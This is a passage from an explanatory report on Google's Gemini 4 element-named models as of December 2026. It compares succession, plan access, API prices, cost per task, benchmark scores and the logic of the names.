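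According to Google Cloud's *model versions* page, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. Google Cloud's release notes for the eleven days after Hydrogen's launch give no retirement date for 3.8 Flash. Google may not count Hydrogen as the next version of Flash, or it may not have set a date yet.

Developers can use shortcut names such as gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest for the newest model in a tier. If Google had pointed the first to Carbon or the second to Hydrogen, it would have shown which model it saw as the successor to that tier. The changelogs record no such switch, but they also record none to 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, so Google may not announce every change of this kind.

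### Successors in the Gemini app

Google released Neon on 18 November to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, who already had Argon, according to a report that day by Levytam (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. Constantin's article describes Neon as replacing Argon in the app. *Google lança Gemini 4 Neon para substituir Argon; veja o que muda* (Fischer, 2026) reports that for AI Pro subscribers Neon replaced both Argon and "o antigo Pro" (the old Pro).

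The evidence for the first replacement is good. Two publications reported it the day after the launch, although both may have relied on the same Google announcement. Google's later posts fit their reports. On 24 November Google told subscribers to choose "Gemini 4 Neon" from the menu in the app, and in early December it listed where people could use Neon, Hydrogen and Carbon but did not mention Argon.

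It is less clear whether Argon or Neon replaced the old Pro. By autumn 2026 the "Pro" option in the model picker probably selected 3.1 Pro, the newest Pro model. Fischer's sentence could mean that "Pro" stayed on the menu beside Argon and Google removed both when Neon arrived, or that Argon replaced "Pro" in October and Neon later replaced Argon. None of the other reports mentions the old Pro option.

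In both cases, an AI Pro subscriber who used to choose "Pro" for difficult questions would now choose Neon. Carbon cannot have replaced 3.1 Pro for AI Pro subscribers, because Google offers Carbon in the app only to AI Ultra subscribers. Ultra subscribers can choose either model, and Google recommends Carbon for the hardest work. Carbon may have replaced 3.1 Pro for them, but no source confirms it.

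Hydrogen became available in the app on 12 November to everyone, including free users. HelenTech's writer found it that week on a personal AI Pro account and on an account with Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations. Hydrogen does the fast, everyday work that Google previously gave to Flash, so it very likely took over from 3.8 Flash in the app, but no source confirms that Google removed 3.8 Flash from the model picker.

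### Successors in Google's own comparisons

Google's choice of comparisons is weaker evidence of which model replaced which than its decisions about the app and the API, because a company can compare two models without replacing either. The comparisons do show which older model Google expected customers to know.

Hydrogen clearly took over from 3.8 Flash. Google compared the two in the launch figures and again in its early-December post, which features a user who gave both models the same prompt for an animated desert ranch. Google compared Neon with the other November models and Carbon with Argon.

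Gemini 3.1 Pro does not appear in any of these comparisons, even where Google wanted a wide range of models. On 25 November Google published a test in which models had to identify 100 chemical compounds from measurements of their fragments. Google used 3.8 Flash to represent lightweight models and Argon and Carbon to represent frontier models. With ordinary internet access, Flash identified less than a quarter of the compounds, and the other two identified between two-thirds and three-quarters. With specialised chemistry tools, all three identified about 97%. Google may still be adding to 3.8 Flash partly because the older model can match the newer ones when it has the right tools.

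Google probably left 3.1 Pro out of its comparisons because it was nine months old and 3.8 Flash already beat it on most published tests. Comparing Carbon with 3.1 Pro would have made Carbon look good but given customers little useful information. Without that comparison, Google doesn't pair the two models anywhere in the app, the API or its published comparisons, although the pairing seems natural because each was the most advanced model in its generation.

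The table gives the position on 6 December 2026. All dates are in 2026.

| Old model | New model | Place | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Carbon | Gemini app | None | No source confirms it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Carbon | API | None | No source confirms it, and 3.1 Pro has no announced retirement date |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Carbon | Google's comparisons | None | No source confirms it |
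| "Pro" option, probably 3.1 Pro | Neon | Gemini app, for AI Pro subscribers | 18 November | Reported only by Fischer |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hydrogen | Gemini app | 12 November | Likely, but no source confirms that 3.8 Flash was removed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hydrogen | API | 12 November | Google's migration advice, but 3.8 Flash has no announced retirement date |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hydrogen | Google's comparisons | 12 November | Confirmed by Google |
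| Argon | Neon | Gemini app | 18 November | Reported by Constantin and Fischer |
| Argon | Carbon | API | 15 December | Announced by Google on 1 December |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | API | 1 December | Confirmed by Google |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | API | 1 December | Confirmed by Google |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | API | 8 October | Confirmed by Google |
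| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | API | 8 October | Confirmed by Google |

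## Which plans and API tiers gave access to each model

In October 2026, Google reduced access on its cheaper plans just before it released Gemini 4 Argon to the public. It restored some of that access in November. By early December anyone could use Hydrogen in the Gemini app, while Neon required Google AI Pro and Carbon required Google AI Ultra. Developers could use Hydrogen on the API's free tier but had to pay for the others.

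### The limits of October 2026

On 3 October Li (2026), in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*, reported that Google had updated a help page with new restrictions. The page, Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, still used the old tier names:

| Plan | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | No | No |
| Google AI Plus | Yes | Yes | No |
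| Google AI Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI Ultra | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The restrictions applied to personal accounts. They began on 9 October for free users, and Google said it would email AI Plus subscribers their start date.

Free users lost the most access. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reports that they were left with only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although Google had released a newer Flash-Lite to developers in July. Eleven months earlier, Google had let free users try Gemini 3 Pro. A later report, *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026), states that free users kept some Flash models, but Google's table lists only Flash-Lite for them.

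AI Plus subscribers lost access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, though later than the press had first expected. Sharma describes an email from Google, shared by a Reddit user, that gave the date as 13 November. From then on, subscribers could not select Pro models in the Gemini app or in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation. They could reopen old chats that had used a Pro model but had to continue them with a different model. To keep Pro, they had to move from a $4.99 plan to a $19.99 one.

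AI Pro subscribers kept all their models and gained Deep Think, an option Google describes as "maximum parallel reasoning". With it on, the model works on several lines of reasoning at once, which uses up the subscriber's allowance faster.

### Auto and the thinking levels

Free users also lost the ability to switch models by hand. On 9 October, Auto, which lets the app choose the model, became the only official option in their model picker, as Li reported in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (2026). If Google's table was complete, Auto could at first select only Flash-Lite, so it worked much like a fixed model.

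Auto lets Google change the model behind it without asking free users to learn a new name. Many free users probably began using Hydrogen through Auto in November, but it is unclear whether they can also select Hydrogen themselves.

In the same update, Google let all users set the thinking level of each model available to them to low, medium or high. A higher level used more of their allowance. This let free users control how long a model spent on an answer, although they could no longer choose which model they used.

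### What each Gemini 4 launch changed

Argon came to the app on 13 October, but only for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. For the next month, AI Plus subscribers could still choose 3.1 Pro but not Argon, which had overtaken it.

Carbon was the first Gemini 4 model included in AI Ultra but not in AI Pro, the second most expensive plan. Google began offering it to AI Ultra subscribers in the app on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Expands Gemini 4 Carbon Access as API Rates Double* (2026). Under the October table, both plans had included the same tiers, and the main reason to pay more was to get more use. With Carbon, an AI Pro subscriber who wanted Google's strongest model had to move from a plan costing $19.99 a month to one costing at least $99.99.

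Two days later Google released Hydrogen to everyone. This more than reversed the October cut for free users. In less than five weeks they had gone from Flash-Lite to a model that was, by Google's figures, faster and more capable than 3.8 Flash.

Hydrogen also softened the loss for AI Plus subscribers, who got it the day before Google removed their Pro models. In September, Artificial Analysis scored 3.1 Pro at 30 and Argon at 53 on its Intelligence Index. Hydrogen later scored one point higher than Argon at its default thinking level. On average, AI Plus subscribers lost a much weaker model than the one they had just gained. Those who preferred 3.1 Pro for a particular job, such as reading long documents, might still have missed it.

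AI Plus subscribers and free users now have the same best model. For $4.99 a month, subscribers get twice the usage allowance, more storage and a choice of Flash models.

Neon replaced Argon in the app and was available to the same groups, so AI Pro subscribers still had two Gemini 4 models to choose from.

### Access in early December

In early December Google published a summary, reproduced by Releasebot, of where people could use its three newest models. The table combines that summary with the evidence on Argon and shows access as of 6 December 2026. The plan columns refer to the Gemini app.

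| Model | Free plan | AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra | Free API | Paid API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neon | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carbon | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Argon | No | No | Replaced by Neon | Replaced by Neon | No | Until 15 December |

Google's summary does not name AI Plus. The plan includes Hydrogen, which Google offers to "everyone in the Gemini app", but not the other two models, which Google lists only for higher plans.

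A developer starting a new project has little reason to choose Argon, since they would have to retest it with Carbon within days.

Google also offers Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon to organisations through Gemini for Business, so an employee may be able to use Carbon at work without a personal AI Ultra subscription.

### Differences in Search, Antigravity and AI Studio

The same subscription can give access to different models in different Google products. Releasebot's copy of the summary gives these rules:

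| Product | Hydrogen | Neon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Everyone | Not listed | AI Ultra, in AI Mode |
| Google Antigravity | Paid AI Pro and AI Ultra | Paid AI Pro and AI Ultra | AI Ultra |
| Google AI Studio | All API tiers | AI Pro, AI Ultra and the paid API tier | AI Ultra and the paid API tier |

An AI Pro subscriber can use Neon in the Gemini app but apparently not in Search. Free users can use Hydrogen in the Gemini app and Search but not in Antigravity.

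Google offers Neon to "all" AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the app, but only to "paid" ones in Antigravity. The difference probably matters for people with free subscriptions, such as college students who got a free year of AI Pro. They can use Neon in the app but may not be able to use it for coding in Antigravity.

Orchestrator may require AI Ultra, because it uses Carbon, which Google lists in Antigravity only for that plan. This is an inference, because the summary does not cover Orchestrator. In November, Google invited scientists to apply for 10,000 free six-month places on Antigravity's highest usage tier.

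Both subscribers and API customers can use AI Studio. An AI Pro subscriber can experiment with Neon there, but sending requests to Neon from a program requires the paid API tier.

### Usage limits

Plans limit how much subscribers can use the models they include. According to Google's help page, the features most likely to exhaust an allowance early are the Pro model, extended thinking, Deep Think, Deep Research, and image, video or music generation. The list predates the element names, but Neon and Carbon need more computing than Hydrogen and presumably use up an allowance faster too. An AI Pro subscriber who uses Neon for every small question could run out sooner than one who uses Hydrogen for routine work.

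AI Ultra subscribers complained in early December that Google had cut their usage limits by 40%. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that subscribers noticed the drop after their allowances reset on 1 December. TechRadar's *'It is unacceptable'* also covers the complaint. The figure comes from users, not Google, so it may not apply to everyone. If Google cut the top plan by that much and left AI Pro unchanged, the top plan would allow 12 times as much use as AI Pro instead of the advertised 20.

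McNeal also reports that the five-hour limit no longer caps use and only spreads the load on Google's computers. That could help a subscriber who does most of a week's work in one long session, even if the total allowance is smaller.

### API prices

The table below uses the standard worldwide rates in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The last column gives the cost of a job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

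| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $12.00 | $44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, longer prompts | $4.00 | $18.00 | $76 |
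| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $30 |

For Carbon, the input costs 10 × $4 = $40 and the output costs 2 × $20 = $40, for a total of $80. The same job would have cost $40 in November, when Google charged introductory prices of $2 for input and $10 for output on both Carbon and Argon.

According to Google Cloud's price list, that offer ended on 30 November 2026 and the higher prices began on 1 December. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* now lists only $4 and $20 for Carbon. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported the increase on the day it took effect. Google Cloud customers had received the discount as a credit for half of what they spent. Security teams with the less restricted versions of Argon and Carbon never got the discount.

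When Neon launched on 18 November, it cost 50% more per token than Carbon, although Google had placed it below Carbon in the range. Since the offer on Carbon ended on 1 December, Neon has cost 25% less than Carbon. Carbon was also slightly cheaper than 3.1 Pro during the offer, but now costs almost twice as much for prompts of ordinary length.

Google charges more for every token in a 3.1 Pro request when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens, but Google Cloud lists no such surcharge for the Gemini 4 models. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs about $1.29 with 3.1 Pro, $1.30 with Carbon and 98 cents with Neon. Neon is now cheaper than 3.1 Pro for customers with very large documents, like the Hacker News developer who wanted a stable Pro model.

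Hydrogen currently costs twice as much per token as 3.8 Flash, but the two will cost the same once the introductory price of 3.8 Flash ends on 31 December. Some developers may still stay with the older model to avoid retesting their programs.

### Charges and discounts beyond the basic price

Few large customers pay exactly the amounts in the table. The biggest discount is for cached input, which is text that Google has kept from an earlier request. An agent resends its instructions and the work so far at every step, so most of its input may be cached. Google charges 5% of the normal input price for cached tokens with Gemini 4 models, compared with 10% for 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash. If 8 million of the example's 10 million input tokens were cached, the job would cost $49.60 with Carbon instead of $80.

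The larger discount also makes the newer models more competitive with the older ones. Cached input costs 7.5 cents per million tokens for both Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash, even at 3.8 Flash's promotional price. From 12 January 2027, however, Google will charge developers 25% more than the normal input price to put text into the cache with Hydrogen and Neon.

Google halves the price of Gemini 4 requests sent through its slower batch service and charges 80% more for faster priority requests. The example job would cost $40 with Carbon in batch mode, the same as at the introductory price, and $144 with priority. Google Cloud customers pay 10% extra for Gemini 4 models if they don't use the worldwide service, for instance because they need their data processed in a particular region.

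Customers get 5,000 free web searches a month across all Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, then pay $14 per thousand. A model can run several searches to answer one question, and Google charges for each.

Google normally does not charge for failed requests. Since 13 November, however, if the connection times out on a Gemini 4 answer longer than 32,000 tokens, the customer still pays for the tokens that can be retrieved. Programs that move from Argon to the slower Carbon risk this charge if they don't allow more time for an answer.

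Developers can use Hydrogen on the free tier without paying for tokens if they accept its data terms. A student building a demonstration might accept those terms, but a hospital with patient records probably could not.

### Why the price per token can mislead

The $30, $60 and $80 totals are calculated with the same number of tokens for each model, but models differ in how much they write and how long they reason, and Google bills reasoning as output. At December prices, the output tokens for Willison's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at the high thinking level would cost about 41 cents with Carbon and 4 cents with Hydrogen. Carbon's drawing would cost about ten times as much even though its price per token is less than three times Hydrogen's.

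Cost per task takes this into account. Artificial Analysis runs each model on the tests in its Intelligence Index and calculates the average cost per task. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon cost $6.44 per task at its highest thinking level, xhigh, and Carbon cost $7.76 at its high thinking level and standard price. Neon's tokens are 25% cheaper than Carbon's, but it used about 15% more output tokens, so the saving per task was 17%. With 15% more output, Neon's bill in the earlier example would rise from $60 to $64.50.

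Those figures use Carbon's price since December. At the introductory price, Carbon would have cost about $3.88 per task. A developer who chose Neon at xhigh in late November to save money would have paid about two-thirds more than with Carbon, though Neon would have finished sooner.

The thinking level made a bigger difference than the choice between the two models. At high, its default level, Neon matched Carbon's performance at less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task. Moving from high to xhigh therefore raised Neon's cost by at least two-thirds and put it one point ahead of Carbon on the index. On GDP.pdf, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis reports, Neon's score fell from 33.4% at high to 28.0% at xhigh.

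The saving per task can also be larger than the difference in token prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Faisal, so Neon's tokens are 25% cheaper. But on Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Neon at xhigh cost $6.86 per task, 46% less than the $12.61 for Opus at its maximum setting, and their scores were almost equal.

In September, Artificial Analysis found that Argon scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but used 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. While Google was selling Argon at half price, it cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. At the standard price, Argon would have cost $3.98. This figure may not be comparable with Carbon's $7.76, because the index may have changed between September and November.

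The difference can be much larger for a particular job than these averages suggest. When Google tested how well its models collected data from scientific papers, Carbon cost about $1.05 per paper and Neon about 38 cents, according to Releasebot. For all 1,036 papers, the totals would be roughly $1,090 and $390. A research group that chose Carbon would therefore pay about $700 more for only slightly better accuracy.

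A model's tools can also change its cost. In Google's chemistry test, specialised tools cut the tokens generated per attempt by nearly three-quarters for 3.8 Flash, half for Argon and nearly a fifth for Carbon. All three models were then about equally accurate, so a laboratory with the tools could use 3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the three per token.

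## What the element names say about size, price and strength

The element names do not rank the Gemini 4 models, and a heavier element does not mean a bigger or stronger model. Hydrogen, named after the lightest of the four elements, is the cheapest and fastest model, but the other three do not follow the order of atomic weight. Argon, named after the heaviest, has the lowest test score.

### Atomic numbers beside dates, prices, speeds and scores

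An element's atomic number is the number of protons in each of its atoms. Google's slide of model speeds left out Argon, so for speed the table uses Simon Willison's pelican drawings at the high thinking level. The index scores for Hydrogen and Neon are for the xhigh level.

| Model | Atomic number | Release to developers, 2026 | Input price per million tokens, December | Time for one drawing | Intelligence Index |
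|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1 | 12 November | $1.50 | 19 s | 54 |
| Carbon | 6 | 10 November | $4.00 | 4 min 11 s | 60 |
| Neon | 10 | 18 November | $3.00 | 1 min 11 s | 61 |
| Argon | 18 | 13 October | $4.00 | 2 min 29 s | 50 |

Four models make six pairs, and counting the pairs that fit gives a simple test of each possible scale.

| If a higher atomic number meant | Pairs that fit, out of six | Where it fails |
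|---|---|---|
| A later release | 2 | Argon came first, and Carbon came before Hydrogen |
| A higher price | 4 | Carbon costs more than Neon and the same as Argon |
| A slower model | 4 | Carbon is slower than Neon and Argon |
| A stronger model | 3 | Argon scores below the other three |

Four matching pairs out of six could easily be chance, since at least four pairs would fit in 9 of the 24 possible orders of the names. Hydrogen also accounts for three of the four matches on both price and speed, so only one of the three pairs among the other models fits on each measure.

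The exception on price was different in November. At the introductory prices listed in 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), only Argon broke the order of atomic numbers, which Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon followed.

Alphabetical order matches the release dates better than atomic number does. Google released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in that order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The match may still be a coincidence, and Google would break the pattern if it named its next model Cobalt, Helium or Krypton, three names that have appeared in leaks.

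Google's internal names may also follow the alphabet. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4“Argon”即将发布，消息称内部测试“Carbon”新版本* (2026) relays a Business Insider report, based on internal documents and screenshots, that Google had tested Gemini 4 versions called Argon, Barium and Carbon. According to the report, the model Google released as Argon was called "Barium-B" internally. Barium is element 56 and argon is element 18, so neither atomic number is likely to describe the model.

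Size is harder to check because Google does not appear to have published the usual measure, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), for any of the four models. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AI「Gemini 4 Neon」発表 Carbonを基に作り替え、API料金は入力3ドル* (2026) reports that Google made Neon by reworking Carbon. Neon produces tokens about twice as fast as Carbon, so it may well be the smaller model, even though neon is the heavier element.

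Atoms can also be ordered by van der Waals radius, a common measure of size. From smallest to largest, the order is hydrogen, neon, carbon, argon. This fits the December prices, when Carbon and Argon tied for the highest price, but not the November prices, and Google is not known to have mentioned it. Elements have so many properties that one was likely to fit some set of prices by chance.

### Strength depends on the test

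Even names meant to show strength would have been hard to choose, because the rankings disagree. On Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Carbon led the text ranking of 22 November with 1,528 points, followed by Argon with 1,520 and Neon with 1,512 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). On the Intelligence Index, however, Argon was eleven points behind Neon.

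The gaps on Arena are tiny. If its points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Neon's about 52% of the time and to Argon's about 51%. 杨 reports that Neon came second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh on a separate ranking of models working as agents.

The difference between Carbon and Argon is much larger in office work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon 1,609 points and Argon 1,483 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long knowledge-work projects. On the chess scale, that lead means Carbon would win about two comparisons in three. Carbon improved most in how it presented its results. A person who mainly chats with Gemini might therefore notice little difference between the two models, but a consultant preparing client reports with them could notice a large one.

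### What "Pro" and "Flash" told a buyer

Tier names were much better than element names at indicating price. In late August, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash both cost less than 3.1 Pro and more than 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a page that tracks API prices. A buyer who knew only the order of the tiers could have told which of any two of these models from different tiers cost more.

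Buyers could not have guessed the size of the price gaps from the tier names. At $1.50 per million input tokens, 3.5 Flash cost three times as much as 3 Flash and only a quarter less than Pro. The names had also become an unreliable guide to strength by then, since the latest Flash models beat 3.1 Pro on most published tests.

The old version numbers helped readers tell which model was newer, but all four element models are numbered 4. 3.8 Flash was obviously the successor to 3.7 Flash, but readers can't tell from the names that Carbon will replace Argon in the API.

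Tier names also stayed the same from one generation to the next, so Google could switch the shortcuts gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 models on 21 January 2026. A similar shortcut for Carbon would be useful only if Google released another Carbon model, such as Gemini 5 Carbon, and it does not appear to have said whether it will.

### Where Google still uses tier names

Google stopped putting tier names on new general-purpose models. But it still sells 3.8 Flash, and its October help page on the app's limits still used the old tiers.

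The element-named models don't yet match the lowest prices in the old range. Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, costs six times as much per input token as 3.1 Flash-Lite did in August, so a company that wants to sort millions of short messages as cheaply as possible still has reason to look for "Flash-Lite" in the name.

Google often uses tier words in the names of its models for other media. In mid-October it listed Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 Lite for images, Veo 3.1 Lite for video, Lyria 3 Pro for music and Gemini Omni Flash, which also makes video. "Nano Banana" doesn't indicate rank any more than "Neon" does, but when Google later needed cheaper and more powerful versions, it added "Lite" and "Pro" to distinguish them. It could do the same with an element name.

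Google dropped the tier name "Flash" from one image model at about the time Argon arrived. Developers had requested Nano Banana 2 as gemini-3.1-flash-image, but its 6 October replacement is gemini-nano-banana-2.1. Google still used the word to describe the new model, promising that it kept "Flash-level speed and cost efficiency".

### Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate

On 2 December Google announced two Gemini 4 models without element names. Gemini 4 Live holds spoken conversations, and Gemini 4 Live Translate translates speech as a person talks. Both names describe what the model does, as Google's earlier names for voice models did. The names also make it clear that Gemini 4 Live follows Gemini 3.8 Live and that Gemini 4 Live Translate follows Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

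According to Google's announcement, reproduced by Releasebot, Gemini 4 Live starts answering in 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second. Live Translate starts in under two seconds, down from more than three, and covers over 70 languages. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that Google kept Gemini 3.8 Live's prices for both models. Google's announcement does not link either model to Hydrogen, Carbon or Neon, so customers cannot tell whether Google built the voice models from one of them.

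Google also replaced the "Extended Thinking" label with a setting. In September it had released two voice models, Gemini 3.8 Live for quick replies and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking for harder requests. With Gemini 4 Live, developers instead raise the thinking level for harder requests. Jesse Hall of LiveKit, which provides tools for voice applications, welcomed having "one model for everything" in a comment that Google published with the launch.

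The element models have thinking levels too, which is another reason you can't tell a model's strength or cost from its name alone. Raising Hydrogen's thinking level from high to xhigh adds more to the Intelligence Index score than switching from Argon to Hydrogen at high.

Google has also used labels for specific jobs alongside the element names. In late November, Google Cloud listed "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber" separately from ordinary Neon, so security customers have to read the full name to tell the two apart.

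### Leaked classes and unreleased names

Leaked code suggests that Google still sorts the Gemini 4 models into tiers internally. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 described the code on 6 December. Google has not confirmed any of it.

| Class in the leaked code | Released models | Unreleased names |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | Argon, Carbon, Neon | Krypton, Cobalt |
| Flash | None reported | None reported |
| Flash-Lite | None reported | Gluon |
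| Other | None reported | Ultra |

The article does not give a class for Hydrogen. Flash is the obvious guess, because Google wrote a guide for developers moving to Hydrogen from 3.8 Flash. Placing Neon in the Pro class fits the Brazilian report that it replaced the old Pro option in the app. So the leak is plausible, though code can contain leftovers and plans that a company later drops.

If the leak is right and Hydrogen is in the Flash class, the names form a very rough scale. A gluon is a massless particle, hydrogen is the lightest element, and all the names in the Pro class belong to heavier elements. Google could be using the names of lighter things for lighter models. But the scale would have only three steps, two of them with a single known name, and it would not help a customer choose between Carbon and Neon. It would also not be safe to assume that Krypton, element 36, will be stronger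 than Cobalt, element 27.

Helium, the second-lightest element, would fit the same pattern, but the evidence for it is poor. According to 自由時報, which cites TestingCatalog, some testers on Arena suspected that a fast model labelled "gemini-4-carbon-high" was a new lightweight model code-named Helium. They were guessing from its speed and its work on programs and 3D scenes.

Rumours about Krypton had started earlier. A video in mid-November showed an animated scene that the model had supposedly built entirely from code. Schock (2026), in *Leak-Verdacht*, traced the video to a tester's post on X and found no benchmark results or statement from Google. He concluded that the only certain fact was that the demonstrations were circulating.

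The name Ultra in the code may not refer to a model. 自由時報 points out that Google already sells a subscription called AI Ultra, so the name doesn't establish that a new flagship is coming. Even the real code names may never reach customers, if Business Insider is right that Argon was called Barium-B until Google picked its public name.

### Reactions to the names

Reviewers have written far more about the models' speed and price than about their names, but some writers have looked for meaning in the elements. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) explained in *刚刚，Gemini 4 Carbon 正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* that argon is a stable gas that protects materials during welding and chip-making, and that carbon can form both soft graphite and hard diamond. A protective gas suits a model that Google gave first to cyber defenders better than the Greek meaning of "argon", which is "idle". Readers can find a flattering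 or unflattering meaning in most elements.

People complained about Gemini names before Google adopted the element names. In November 2024 Google released an experimental model called gemini-exp-1121, a week after gemini-exp-1114. The digits stood for the date, so 1121 meant 21 November. Willison (2024), in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, called both names and the name of a rival OpenAI model "all so, so bad", although the dates did show which Gemini model was newer.

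The best argument for the element names is that they need not imply a rank. The name "Flash" had come to make good models seem inferior. After four Flash releases in a row, the headline of Shao's *Fortune* article still described the flagship as "nowhere to be seen". With element names, Google can release a fast, cheap model without labelling it second-best, and can sell several strong models at once. Carbon and Neon are so close in ability that calling one Pro and the other Flash would have exaggerated the difference.

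The drawback is that buyers have to look up the order, and the press had to explain it at every launch. Constantin told readers that Neon "sits between" Hydrogen and Carbon, and 凤凰网 listed the prices of all three other models beside Neon's. Buyers also have to keep checking because the range and prices have changed so often. This is a minor nuisance for a company that tests every model on its own work before buying. For someone who opens the app twice a week, a familiar word like "Pro" was probably more useful, even though it was sometimes wrong.

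Google does not appear to have answered criticism of the names. It declined to comment on the Business Insider report about Barium-B and Carbon, according to IT之家. It did give customers a short guide to the three newest models in its early-December post, reproduced by Releasebot, where it wrote that Neon "bridges the two" others.
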